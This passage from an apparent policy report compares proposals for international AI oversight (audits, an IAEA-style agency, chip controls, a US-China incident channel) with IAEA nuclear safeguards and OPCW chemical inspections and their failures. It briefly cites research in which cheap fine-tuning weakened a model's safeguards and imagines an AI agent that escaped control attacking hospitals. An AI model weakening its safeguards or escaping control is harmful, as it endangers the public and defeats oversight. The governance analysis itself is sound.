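Trager and colleagues cite two encouraging figures, though neither proves that audits work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But aircraft improved enormously over that period, and Trager and colleagues themselves give much of the credit for safety to national regulators, airlines and airports. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. That shows countries adopted the rules, but nobody can measure very well how much money laundering this prevented.

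Even if the audits work, banning products from a country that fails one would be harder in AI than it usually is in aviation. The United States can bar a small country's airline with little disruption at home. But the United States and China develop most of the leading AI models, so if either failed an audit, other countries would have to ban products that their own hospitals, banks and ministries use every day. It's hard to imagine Germany or Kenya doing that. CAISI's mandate to guard against burdensome foreign regulation also suggests that the current US government would fight such a ban.

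Certification is better suited to stopping a smaller country from becoming a haven for careless developers. Even there, an import ban would do little to keep out an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

### An agency with control over chips

Chips are physical goods, and some proposals rely on them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centres directly. It would grow in five stages:

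1. National AI institutes test frontier models.
2. They share information and methods through their international network.
3. Governments agree on common safety standards at AI summits.
4. The agency monitors whether companies keep to the standards, beginning with whether they have published the safety policies they promised.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres.

CAISI, UK AISI and the network have partly completed the first two stages. National institutes would keep running the benchmarks, while the agency would write common methods and compare companies' statements with independent findings. Belfield also suggests that the agency's auditors might eventually run tests inside data centres, mainly to check whether the facilities and processes met the standards. Of the six jobs, the agency would do the second and part of the sixth.

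Countries would cooperate to keep buying chips. Under what Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to sell large numbers of the newest AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports to countries outside the IAEA's safeguards. Chips suit this purpose in part because only a few companies, all in the United States or friendly countries, control the main steps in making them. Chips also go out of date so quickly that a country can't rely on a stockpile for long. Since the restricted chips are only about one in 400,000 of all chips, the rest of the chip trade could continue as usual.

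The agreement would need a way to find smuggled chips. Belfield suggests sending a chip a coded challenge and timing its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip 8,000 kilometres farther away than its owner claimed would reply at least 80 milliseconds late. This would show where the chip was, but not whether the model it was training could help a poisoner.

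The rules would also need frequent updating. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ operations of training computation as an example of a threshold for extra scrutiny, and a year later Belfield used 10²⁶. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so only the lower threshold would have covered it. Belfield admits that the plan becomes much less attractive if developers learn to train powerful models with far fewer chips.

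Critics of an IAEA for AI object that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons before they founded the IAEA, but have no such agreement on AI. Belfield replies that test results can supply the missing evidence. This is a good argument for benchmarks, but it means somebody has to run convincing ones before governments will agree to an agency.

Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency would leave out China's open-weight developers. China could also easily see a chip agreement among American allies as a way to lock in American dominance. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it saw the plan that way, according to one of the 43 works that Hatz (2025) reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Belfield responds that export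 controls already deny China the best chips, and that the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access.

A more recent proposal, Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), also relies on chips, but its aim is to keep open-weight models available, since many countries can't train their own. Gomes would build safeguards into the hardware that runs these models. Chips would produce verifiable records of large computations, and a multilateral body with a role like the IAEA's would oversee the system. Gomes treats safety tests before release as a separate measure and gives the agency no particular part in them. One reason not to rely on those tests is that users can change a model afterwards. Gomes cites research in which ten training examples, costing under $0.20, were enough to weaken a model's safeguards.

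### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

Any agency meant to cover the leading models would need both the United States and China. President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

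Each government then published its own account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both governments say the two countries will hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council said "in November 2026". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the State Council's English text still calls it AI.

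The quoted passages don't mention testing, inspections or an agency, or define what counts as an incident. The channel could still be valuable. If a Chinese company lost control of an AI agent that was attacking American hospitals, officials would have an agreed way to warn Washington. As Wasil notes, the IAEA has an emergency centre for nuclear accidents that serves a similar purpose. But a hotline wouldn't do any of the six jobs involved in running a benchmark.

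The United States and China could start checking each other's AI models without an international agency. Under the START treaties, which Wasil and colleagues describe, American and Russian officials inspected each other's nuclear forces and settled disputes in a joint commission. CAISI and a Chinese institute could similarly run an agreed test on models from the other country. But Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in New START the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. A dispute over Taiwan or chip exports could end AI testing just as quickly.

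## How nuclear inspections work and where they have failed

IAEA inspectors, the model for many of these proposals, are mostly auditors. A government declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors check that it is still there and still in peaceful use. The IAEA began to search seriously for undeclared material only after 1991, when it learned that it had missed a large weapons programme in Iraq.

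### What inspectors try to detect

The IAEA measures diversion, the removal of material from peaceful use, in "significant quantities". Its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. (Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and at least 20% of highly enriched uranium.) Both amounts allow for losses during manufacture, and they aren't especially cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

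Inspectors also have to notice a diversion in time. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts if it had already prepared everything else. It then sets a "timeliness goal" for detection:

| Material | Time needed to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
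| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A state that diverted metal could therefore finish the parts before the next monthly check, though it would still have to assemble the weapon.

### From the declaration to the Security Council

For a state without nuclear weapons, the process has seven steps:

1. *Declaration.* The government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and hands over the design of each facility. Under the current rules it must send the first design information as soon as it decides to build. The older rules let it wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors then check that the building matches the drawings.

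2. *Accounting.* Each plant records all the material that enters and leaves, and the government sends regular reports to the IAEA in Vienna.

3. *Seals and cameras.* Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms, so that they don't have to measure everything again at each visit. If they find a broken seal or a gap in the recording, they do.

4. *Inspections.* Inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports. They count items, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and take small samples for chemical analysis. The most thorough visit comes when the plant takes stock of everything it holds, usually once a year.

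5. *Environmental samples.* Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories look for particles too small to see. If an operator claims to enrich uranium to 5% and the cloths pick up particles at 60%, the operator has something to explain.

6. *Annual conclusion.* The IAEA combines these results with satellite images and other information, and publishes what it can conclude about each group of states.

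7. *Referral.* If a government leaves a serious problem unresolved, the Director General reports it to the Board of Governors. The Board can find the state in "non-compliance" and report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions.

Several of these steps overlap because there are many ways to cheat. The IAEA's glossary mentions dummy fuel assemblies, false records and interference with cameras. A state could also borrow material from another plant for the length of an inspection. A seal on the other plant's store would make that harder.

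### Material accounting at a large plant

Inspectors can count reactor fuel, because it comes in separate rods and assemblies, and the books should balance exactly. The hard cases are plants that handle nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas. Some of it sticks to pipes, and every measurement has an error. For each accounting period, the operator calculates the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

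MUF = (PB + X) − (Y + PE),

where PB is the amount at the beginning, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the amount found at the end.

Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium. It receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and measures 360 kg in stock at the end of the year. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 8,300 − 8,260 = 40 kg, or five significant quantities of 8 kg each.

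A 40 kg gap is weak evidence of theft. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1% at plants of this kind. For 8,000 kg of material, that is a standard error of 80 kg, ten times the amount that inspectors want to detect. If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant with no theft would show a gap of 40 kg or more, in either direction, in about 62% of years.

For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a theft, while wrongly suspecting an honest plant 5% of the time, the loss would have to be about 3.3 standard errors, which is 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Detecting a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence would require an uncertainty of about 0.03%. The 1% figure dates from the 1970s, and a modern plant may measure more accurately, but its uncertainty would have to be less than a thirtieth of that figure.

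Inspectors therefore also calculate the material balance more often. In a month the plant handles about 667 kg, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg, so a sudden theft of 25 kg would stand out. But a thief who took 700 g a month would still have a significant quantity within a year. Inspectors also add up the MUF over several periods, because random errors tend to cancel out while repeated small thefts accumulate. However, a badly calibrated scale can produce the same steady drift as repeated thefts.

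Inspectors also test the operator's instruments against standards of known content and take their own samples. They compare the plant's design with what they find on site, looking for any route by which plutonium could leave unmeasured, and put cameras and seals along the known routes. At the largest plants, the IAEA's confidence depends at least as much on this monitoring as on the material accounting.

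### Resources and annual conclusions

The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. In 2024 it carried out slightly more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of two or three each.

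The safeguards department has several hundred staff and a regular budget of well over €100 million a year. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of its extra checks in Iran alone, beyond ordinary safeguards, at €10.4 million a year, of which voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million. The IAEA has complained that safeguards funding hasn't kept pace with demand, and its head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, expects the work to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power.

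The annual conclusions differ a great deal in strength. A table from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, gives the numbers for 2024, which add up as follows:

| Number of states | The IAEA's conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|
| 75 | All nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use |
| 92 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| 8 | The particular material and facilities under safeguards remained in peaceful use, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
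| 15 | No conclusion |

The 15 states without a conclusion have little or no nuclear material and old agreements that exempt them from most checks. The IAEA decided it could no longer vouch for them on that basis. The group of eight is India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

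The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections voluntarily, and the IAEA applied safeguards at only ten selected facilities across all five. An AI agency on the same terms would have its weakest powers in the United States and China.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, and found the declared material where it should be. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the power to go almost anywhere in the country, and they discovered a secret uranium enrichment programme that employed thousands of people. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors hadn't entered.

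The inspectors had accounted correctly for the material Iraq declared, but the Iraqi government had built a second programme that it did not declare. Safeguards agreements covered all the nuclear material in a country, so in principle the IAEA could ask about undeclared sites, but in practice its inspectors kept to the declared ones. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat the system before 1991 as a separate stage in the history of safeguards.

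In 1993 the IAEA started a reform called Programme 93+2 to check whether a government's declaration was complete as well as correct. It could adopt some measures, such as taking environmental samples at declared sites, immediately under its existing agreements. The rest needed new legal powers, which the agency set out in the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

A state that accepts the protocol must declare not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, its fuel-related research that uses no nuclear material, and its manufacture and export of equipment such as centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium). Inspectors can visit many more places, usually at a day's notice, under limits that protect commercial secrets. A hidden enrichment plant needs thousands of centrifuges, so inspectors who can visit the workshops that make them may notice that more centrifuges leave than the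 known plants receive.

The IAEA will conclude that *all* of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the state has the Additional Protocol in force. A state that receives this conclusion can then have fewer routine inspections. By the end of 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol. The IAEA had reached this conclusion for 75 of them, and 71 of those were under the reduced inspection regime.

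The protocol addresses Iraq's method of cheating well, because inspectors could now ask to see the other buildings at Tuwaitha. But governments can refuse to sign or ratify it. North Korea never accepted it, and Iran, which signed in 2003, never ratified it.

### Syria's hidden reactor

After the reforms, Syria built a secret reactor at Deir al-Zor, in the east of the country. The IAEA did not know about it when Israeli aircraft bombed it in 2007, and can't blame the old system for missing it. According to Murphy (2026), IAEA chief Rafael Grossi says the reactor was almost complete and of a type that could quickly produce material for nuclear weapons.

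Bashar al-Assad's government insisted the site was an ordinary military base. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the site was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council took no action, and Syria didn't cooperate.

The investigation began to make progress again in 2024, when inspectors took environmental samples at three places with suspected links to the reactor. They found many particles of chemically processed uranium at one of them, The Jerusalem Post reported. Assad fell at the end of that year, and the new government let inspectors visit several sites in August 2026. At one, Grossi said, they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural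 uranium metal. According to Al-Monitor (2026), 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods.

The IAEA also found that Syria had failed to declare a fuel factory and a fuel store, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). On 9 September the Board agreed without objection that Syria was no longer non-compliant. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities* reports that the uranium will stay in Syria under IAEA oversight.

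The IAEA can reasonably reply that Syria had no Additional Protocol in force, that environmental sampling worked, and that its inspectors found the fuel within days once they had access. But the fuel was missing from Syria's declarations for about 19 years after the bombing. For much of that time, the IAEA concluded each year that Syria's *declared* material remained in peaceful use, which was true but did not cover the fuel hidden behind the walls.

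### North Korea, where detection was quick

In North Korea, the inspectors did quickly catch the government lying about its plutonium. After the country's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples to check this.

They could date the work from the way plutonium decays. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, so the ratio of the two works as a clock. The share of plutonium-241 that has decayed after *t* years is

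1 − 2^(−t / 14.35),

or about 5% after one year and 13% after three. The North Korean samples gave several different dates, which meant that workers had separated plutonium on several occasions and that the government might be hiding more of it.

The IAEA had seen American satellite photographs of two North Korean sites that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. In February 1993 it demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board reported the case to the Security Council in April. The Council asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions.

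The United States then negotiated a freeze, monitored by IAEA inspectors, that began in 1994 and collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, withdrew from the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Inspectors returned for a time under another agreement, but the government expelled them again in 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists being ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested" among the agency's priorities.

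Detection led to a freeze that kept North Korea's plutonium reactor shut for eight years, and governments could have used that time better. But the inspectors could not make a determined government let them stay, and other governments judged the available ways of forcing it too dangerous or too costly.

### Iran before the attacks

IAEA inspectors failed to detect an enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz and hadn't yet declared. An exile group revealed the plant in 2002. The inspectors then uncovered a long history of undeclared work, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran limited its programme and accepted unusually close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018.

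In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had been following voluntarily. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges, so they could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had. They could still visit the declared enrichment plants, where the accounting worked well. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. If all 440.9 kg was enriched to 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

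The IAEA was also still investigating four places where Iran had used or kept nuclear material without declaring it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* says the May 2025 findings included clear evidence that Iran had broken its obligations, but no evidence of a current secret weapons programme. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA arranged to inspect it on 13 June.

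### Access in Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA cancelled the Isfahan visit, stopped all verification work in Iran and withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, and the IAEA replied that no state can suspend a safeguards agreement.

In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, when the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. By February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once except the Karun power plant, according to PBS. But Iran didn't let them into the bombed sites.

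A second round of American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its work again. Inspectors returned on 1–3 June, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In November Grossi told the Board that Bushehr was again the only place they had inspected in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities were undamaged in the 2025 attacks.

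The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within a month. It hasn't been able to check Iran's stock, more than ten times that amount, for nearly 18 months. It doesn't know how much is left, where it is or whether Iran is enriching more. Satellite images have shown regular traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored some of the material, but they can't show what the vehicles carried. The IAEA also doesn't know exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

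Iran blames the attacks for the disruption. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The argument has some merit. Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and a government that expects more bombing has an obvious reason not to disclose where its uranium is. But the United States, Britain, France and Germany point to Grossi's assurances that no technical obstacle now prevents access to the bombed sites. Inspectors are also shut out of the undamaged sites, which bomb damage can't explain.

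The Board remains divided about what to do. Russia's delegation to the IAEA argued in its *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (November 2025) that nothing in Grossi's report called for a resolution. In June 2026 the Board passed another resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. In this resolution, which the IAEA published under the same title as Grossi's report, the Board noted that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the Iranian material it had been unable to verify, and regretted that Iran had still not remedied its non-compliance. The Board also left open when it would send the Security Council the formal report on the non-compliance it had found a year earlier.

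No state is known to have built a nuclear weapon from material that was under IAEA safeguards at the time. The inspectors also can't be blamed for losing track of Iran's uranium, which they had measured almost to the last kilogram before the bombing. Other governments, which ignored Syria, have negotiated with Iran and restored UN sanctions in September 2025, and two of them have bombed it, but none of this has brought the inspectors back to the enriched uranium.

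## How chemical weapons inspections work and how their laboratories are tested

Most OPCW inspections now take place at ordinary chemical plants that have never made a weapon. Inspectors have to check these plants without learning their trade secrets. The OPCW relies on national laboratories to analyse its most important samples, and it regularly tests these laboratories with samples whose contents only the test organisers know.

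### What governments and companies declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical that somebody makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. But the OPCW needs lists to decide which plants to inspect, so the Convention has three, called schedules:

- *Schedule 1* covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin and VX. A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks.
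- *Schedule 2* covers chemicals that industry uses on a modest scale. One is thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and also of mustard gas.
- *Schedule 3* covers chemicals that industry uses in very large amounts, such as phosgene, a weapon of the First World War that now goes into plastics.

Companies report to their own government, which sends a declaration to the OPCW every year. A plant generally has to report if it handles more than one tonne of a Schedule 2 chemical or makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. Plants that make over 200 tonnes of other organic chemicals also have to report, because some of them could switch to making weapons.

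Members also declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons for destruction under OPCW supervision, according to the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA, 2025). All of it has been destroyed, the last by the United States in July 2023. The total excludes any weapons that governments did not disclose. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Convention.

The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026, according to India (2025), which urged it to return in 2027 to the usual pre-pandemic number of 241. The OPCW has roughly 500 staff, including more than 100 inspectors. Its regular budget is somewhat over €80 million a year, less than the IAEA spends on safeguards alone, and some of its work depends on extra contributions from members. Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted its funding for finding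 and destroying chemical weapons.

### A routine visit to a chemical plant

A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, and a Schedule 3 plant gets 120. The inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and look for scheduled chemicals that the company hasn't declared.

Inspections sometimes also include sampling. *Chemical Analysis in Verification* (Forman and Gregg, 2014) explains that the plant's own workers collect the samples, following the plant's safety rules. The inspectors then use a portable instrument that separates a mixture into its components and produces a "fingerprint" of each one. Software compares the fingerprints with an OPCW database of more than 5,000 chemicals.

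NIST developed the software for the OPCW. To protect trade secrets, the software can show inspectors only the chemicals that match the database. This would hide a secret ingredient in a company's paint, but it would also hide a new nerve agent that was missing from the database. A poster from the OPCW laboratory lists both the gaps in the database and this restricted mode among the limits of chemical analysis.

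By July 2014 inspectors had taken samples on only 68 visits to Schedule 2 plants. Most routine inspections therefore depended on records and on what the inspectors could see.

### The timetable of a challenge inspection

Routine inspections cover declared plants. The American Chemical Society explains that under the Convention, a member can also request a challenge inspection at any location in another member's territory. The detailed rules are in *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a section of the treaty's verification annex reproduced by FAS.

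Suppose Country A suspects that Country B is making nerve agent in a building on an army base.

1. *Request.* Country A tells the OPCW which site it suspects, which rule it thinks Country B has broken and what the evidence is. The Director-General has to acknowledge the request within an hour.

2. *Possible veto.* The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither country can vote. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.

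3. *Arrival.* Country B learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. The team can't include anyone from either country, but Country A may send an observer.

4. *Perimeter.* Country B has 24 hours from the team's arrival to accept the boundary that Country A drew around the site, or propose another that encloses all of it. It must bring the team there within 36 hours of arrival. If they still disagree, they can negotiate for another 72 hours, after which Country B's boundary applies.

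5. *Access.* Country B must let the inspectors inside the boundary that Country A requested no later than 108 hours after they landed.

6. *Inspection.* The team has up to 84 hours for its work, unless Country B agrees to more.

7. *Report.* The inspectors send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office, and the final report is due within 30 days of the inspection. The Council then considers whether Country B broke the Convention and whether Country A abused its right to ask.

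A delay of 108 hours, or four and a half days, gives Country B time to clean up. To make this harder, the rules give it 12 hours from the team's arrival to start recording the vehicles that leave the site. Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they watch the exits themselves and can check departing lorries, but not people or their private cars. They can also sample air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. Residue in the drains would be harder to remove than a laboratory bench, which might fit in a few cars.

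Inside the site, the inspectors and Country B negotiate what the inspectors may see, an arrangement called managed access. Country B can put away documents, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict the chemical analysis to scheduled chemicals and what they break down into. It can also limit the inspectors to a share of the buildings, provided the inspectors choose which ones. If the base has 20 buildings and they pick five at random, they have a 25% chance of entering the one with the nerve agent. Country B can't know which five they will pick, so hiding the agent in any building would be a considerable risk.

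Country B must also make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it hides is unrelated to the accusation. It could lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may hide things to protect its national security, but not to conceal a violation. If it does conceal one, the inspectors can't force a door open and can only report that Country B refused access.

### Why nobody has requested one

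No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997, including those that accused other members of cheating. The United States repeatedly accused Iran in the Convention's early years and never requested an inspection. The most favourable explanation for the lack of requests is that governments don't cheat because they know inspectors could come. That can't be ruled out, but it doesn't explain why governments that made accusations didn't ask for inspections.

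Fear of failure is a bigger reason why governments are reluctant to request inspections. If inspectors arrive after a clean-up and find nothing, the accused government will say that the inspectors cleared it. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site, and it can expect a request to inspect one of its own military bases in return.

Governments can also take less confrontational steps, such as asking each other for explanations or inviting OPCW experts onto their territory to collect evidence after an attack. In Syria, the OPCW had special arrangements for visiting sites and investigating attacks, which reduced the need for a challenge inspection.

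Disuse probably makes the problem worse, because the first request in three decades would look like a much graver accusation than it would if requests were common. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent. In the meantime, the OPCW holds practice inspections, but these can't show how a government with something to hide would behave.

### The designated laboratories

An OPCW finding can amount to an accusation against a government, which will look for mistakes in the chemistry. The OPCW therefore sends important samples to independent laboratories that have passed its tests. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 of these "designated laboratories" in 24 countries as of March 2026. China, Russia, India and the United States have two each, and Iran has one. Most of the 29 belong to defence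 ministries or other government bodies, so the system depends more on their technical record than on their political independence.

A laboratory needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the same standard that some people want AI testing laboratories to meet. It must also do well in the OPCW's proficiency tests, which take place twice a year. Each test works like this:

1. One designated laboratory prepares the samples and another helps to mark the answers. In the test that ended in March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one evaluated the results. Both jobs earn an A if the laboratory does them well.

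2. The preparing laboratory adds, or "spikes", several relevant chemicals to the samples, normally at one to ten parts per million or more. One part per million is like four drops of ink in a 200-litre barrel of water, in Forman and Gregg's comparison.

3. The participants learn the scenario, such as an inspection of a suspected weapons site, but not which chemicals to look for. The possibilities are practically endless.

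4. Each participant has 15 days to identify the chemicals and report. It must identify each one by at least two different techniques that agree, give its structure and attach all the supporting data.

5. The OPCW discusses the preliminary results with the participants, who then have two weeks to comment.

The OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) sets most of these rules. The test is about identification, so a laboratory doesn't have to measure how much of each chemical is present. The grades are:

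| Grade | Result |
|---|---|
| A | Identified every spiked chemical |
| B | Identified all but one |
| C | Identified more than it missed |
| D | Identified fewer than half |
| F | Reported a chemical that couldn't have been there, or missed the deadline |

To keep its designation in good standing, a laboratory needs three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three tests. It can therefore miss only one chemical across all three tests. The last three tests had 22 chemicals in total, so a laboratory needed a success rate of at least 95%.

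The OPCW is much harsher on false alarms than on omissions. In the 2025 test that ended in August, Slovakia's laboratory correctly identified six of the seven chemicals and got a B. Algeria's also identified six, but it reported one chemical that wasn't in the samples and got an F (OPCW, 2025). If a laboratory misses a nerve agent in a real sample, a second laboratory may still find it, but a false report could lead to an accusation against an innocent country.

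Laboratories can also fail by not proving their answers. In the following test, Hungary's laboratory named all seven chemicals correctly but got a D because its data weren't sufficient to prove any of them, according to OPCW (2026).

### Romania's laboratory over three tests

Romania's military laboratory took part in the last three tests whose results the OPCW has included in its designation list:

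| Test | Spiked chemicals | Chemicals it reported | Chemicals it proved | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56th, October 2024 – March 2025 | 8 | 5 | 2 | D |
| 57th, April – August 2025 | 7 | 6 | 5 | C |
| 58th, October 2025 – March 2026 | 7 | 7 | 6 | B |

In the 56th test, the Romanian laboratory missed three chemicals and had too little data for another three (OPCW, 2025). After a result like that, a laboratory must explain the cause in writing and say what it has done to address the problem before it can enter another test. By the 58th test, the Romanian laboratory found every chemical, and its data fell short for only one.

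The tests weren't equally hard, so the grades don't necessarily show steady improvement. In the 57th test, only two of the 17 ordinary participants got an A, and at least 11 laboratories missed the same chemical. In the 58th, 12 of 25 got an A. Romania's C in the 57th may therefore be as impressive as its later B. The OPCW doesn't adjust grades for difficulty because it wants to know whether a laboratory can do the job rather than how it ranks.

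Grades of D, C and B don't meet the requirement. The OPCW says that four designated laboratories are suspended but doesn't name them. Only four laboratories on its list have grades that fall short, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. If the Romanian laboratory gets A's in its next two tests, its last three grades will be a B and two A's, which meets the requirement.

Laboratories need a separate designation to analyse blood, urine and tissue, where the chemicals are usually hundreds of times more dilute. The OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015) requires two A's, or an A and a B, in the last two biomedical tests. A laboratory is suspended if it gets a single C, and loses its designation if it reports a false alarm or colludes with another laboratory.

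### From the site to two laboratories

When inspectors take a real sample, they normally split it into eight portions. They give one to the inspected government so that it can check the results, use two for analysis on site, and keep five for outside laboratories. If the Director-General decides on outside analysis, at least two laboratories each analyse a portion independently.

The OPCW also checks the laboratories while they do this work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* describes a delivery as three containers without identifying labels: the real sample, a control and a blank. The OPCW spikes the control with known chemicals, and the blank should contain none of them. If a laboratory misses the chemicals in the control or finds some in the blank, the OPCW has reason to doubt its other results.

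A laboratory that does satisfactory work on real samples can receive an A in the next proficiency test, under the OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015). The OPCW doesn't disclose which laboratories worked on which case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. This secrecy protects the laboratories from political pressure, but it also prevents outsiders from looking up the record of the laboratories behind a finding.

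The system can work quickly. On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. A UN team that included OPCW staff collected samples there between 26 and 29 August, and the samples reached the OPCW's laboratory late on 30 August. The OPCW split them there instead of in Syria and sent them to four other laboratories on 2 and 4 September. Two analysed the environmental samples and two the medical ones, and all four had sent preliminary results by 10 September. The results showed that sarin had been used, but the UN team had no mandate to say who had used it.

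### Syria

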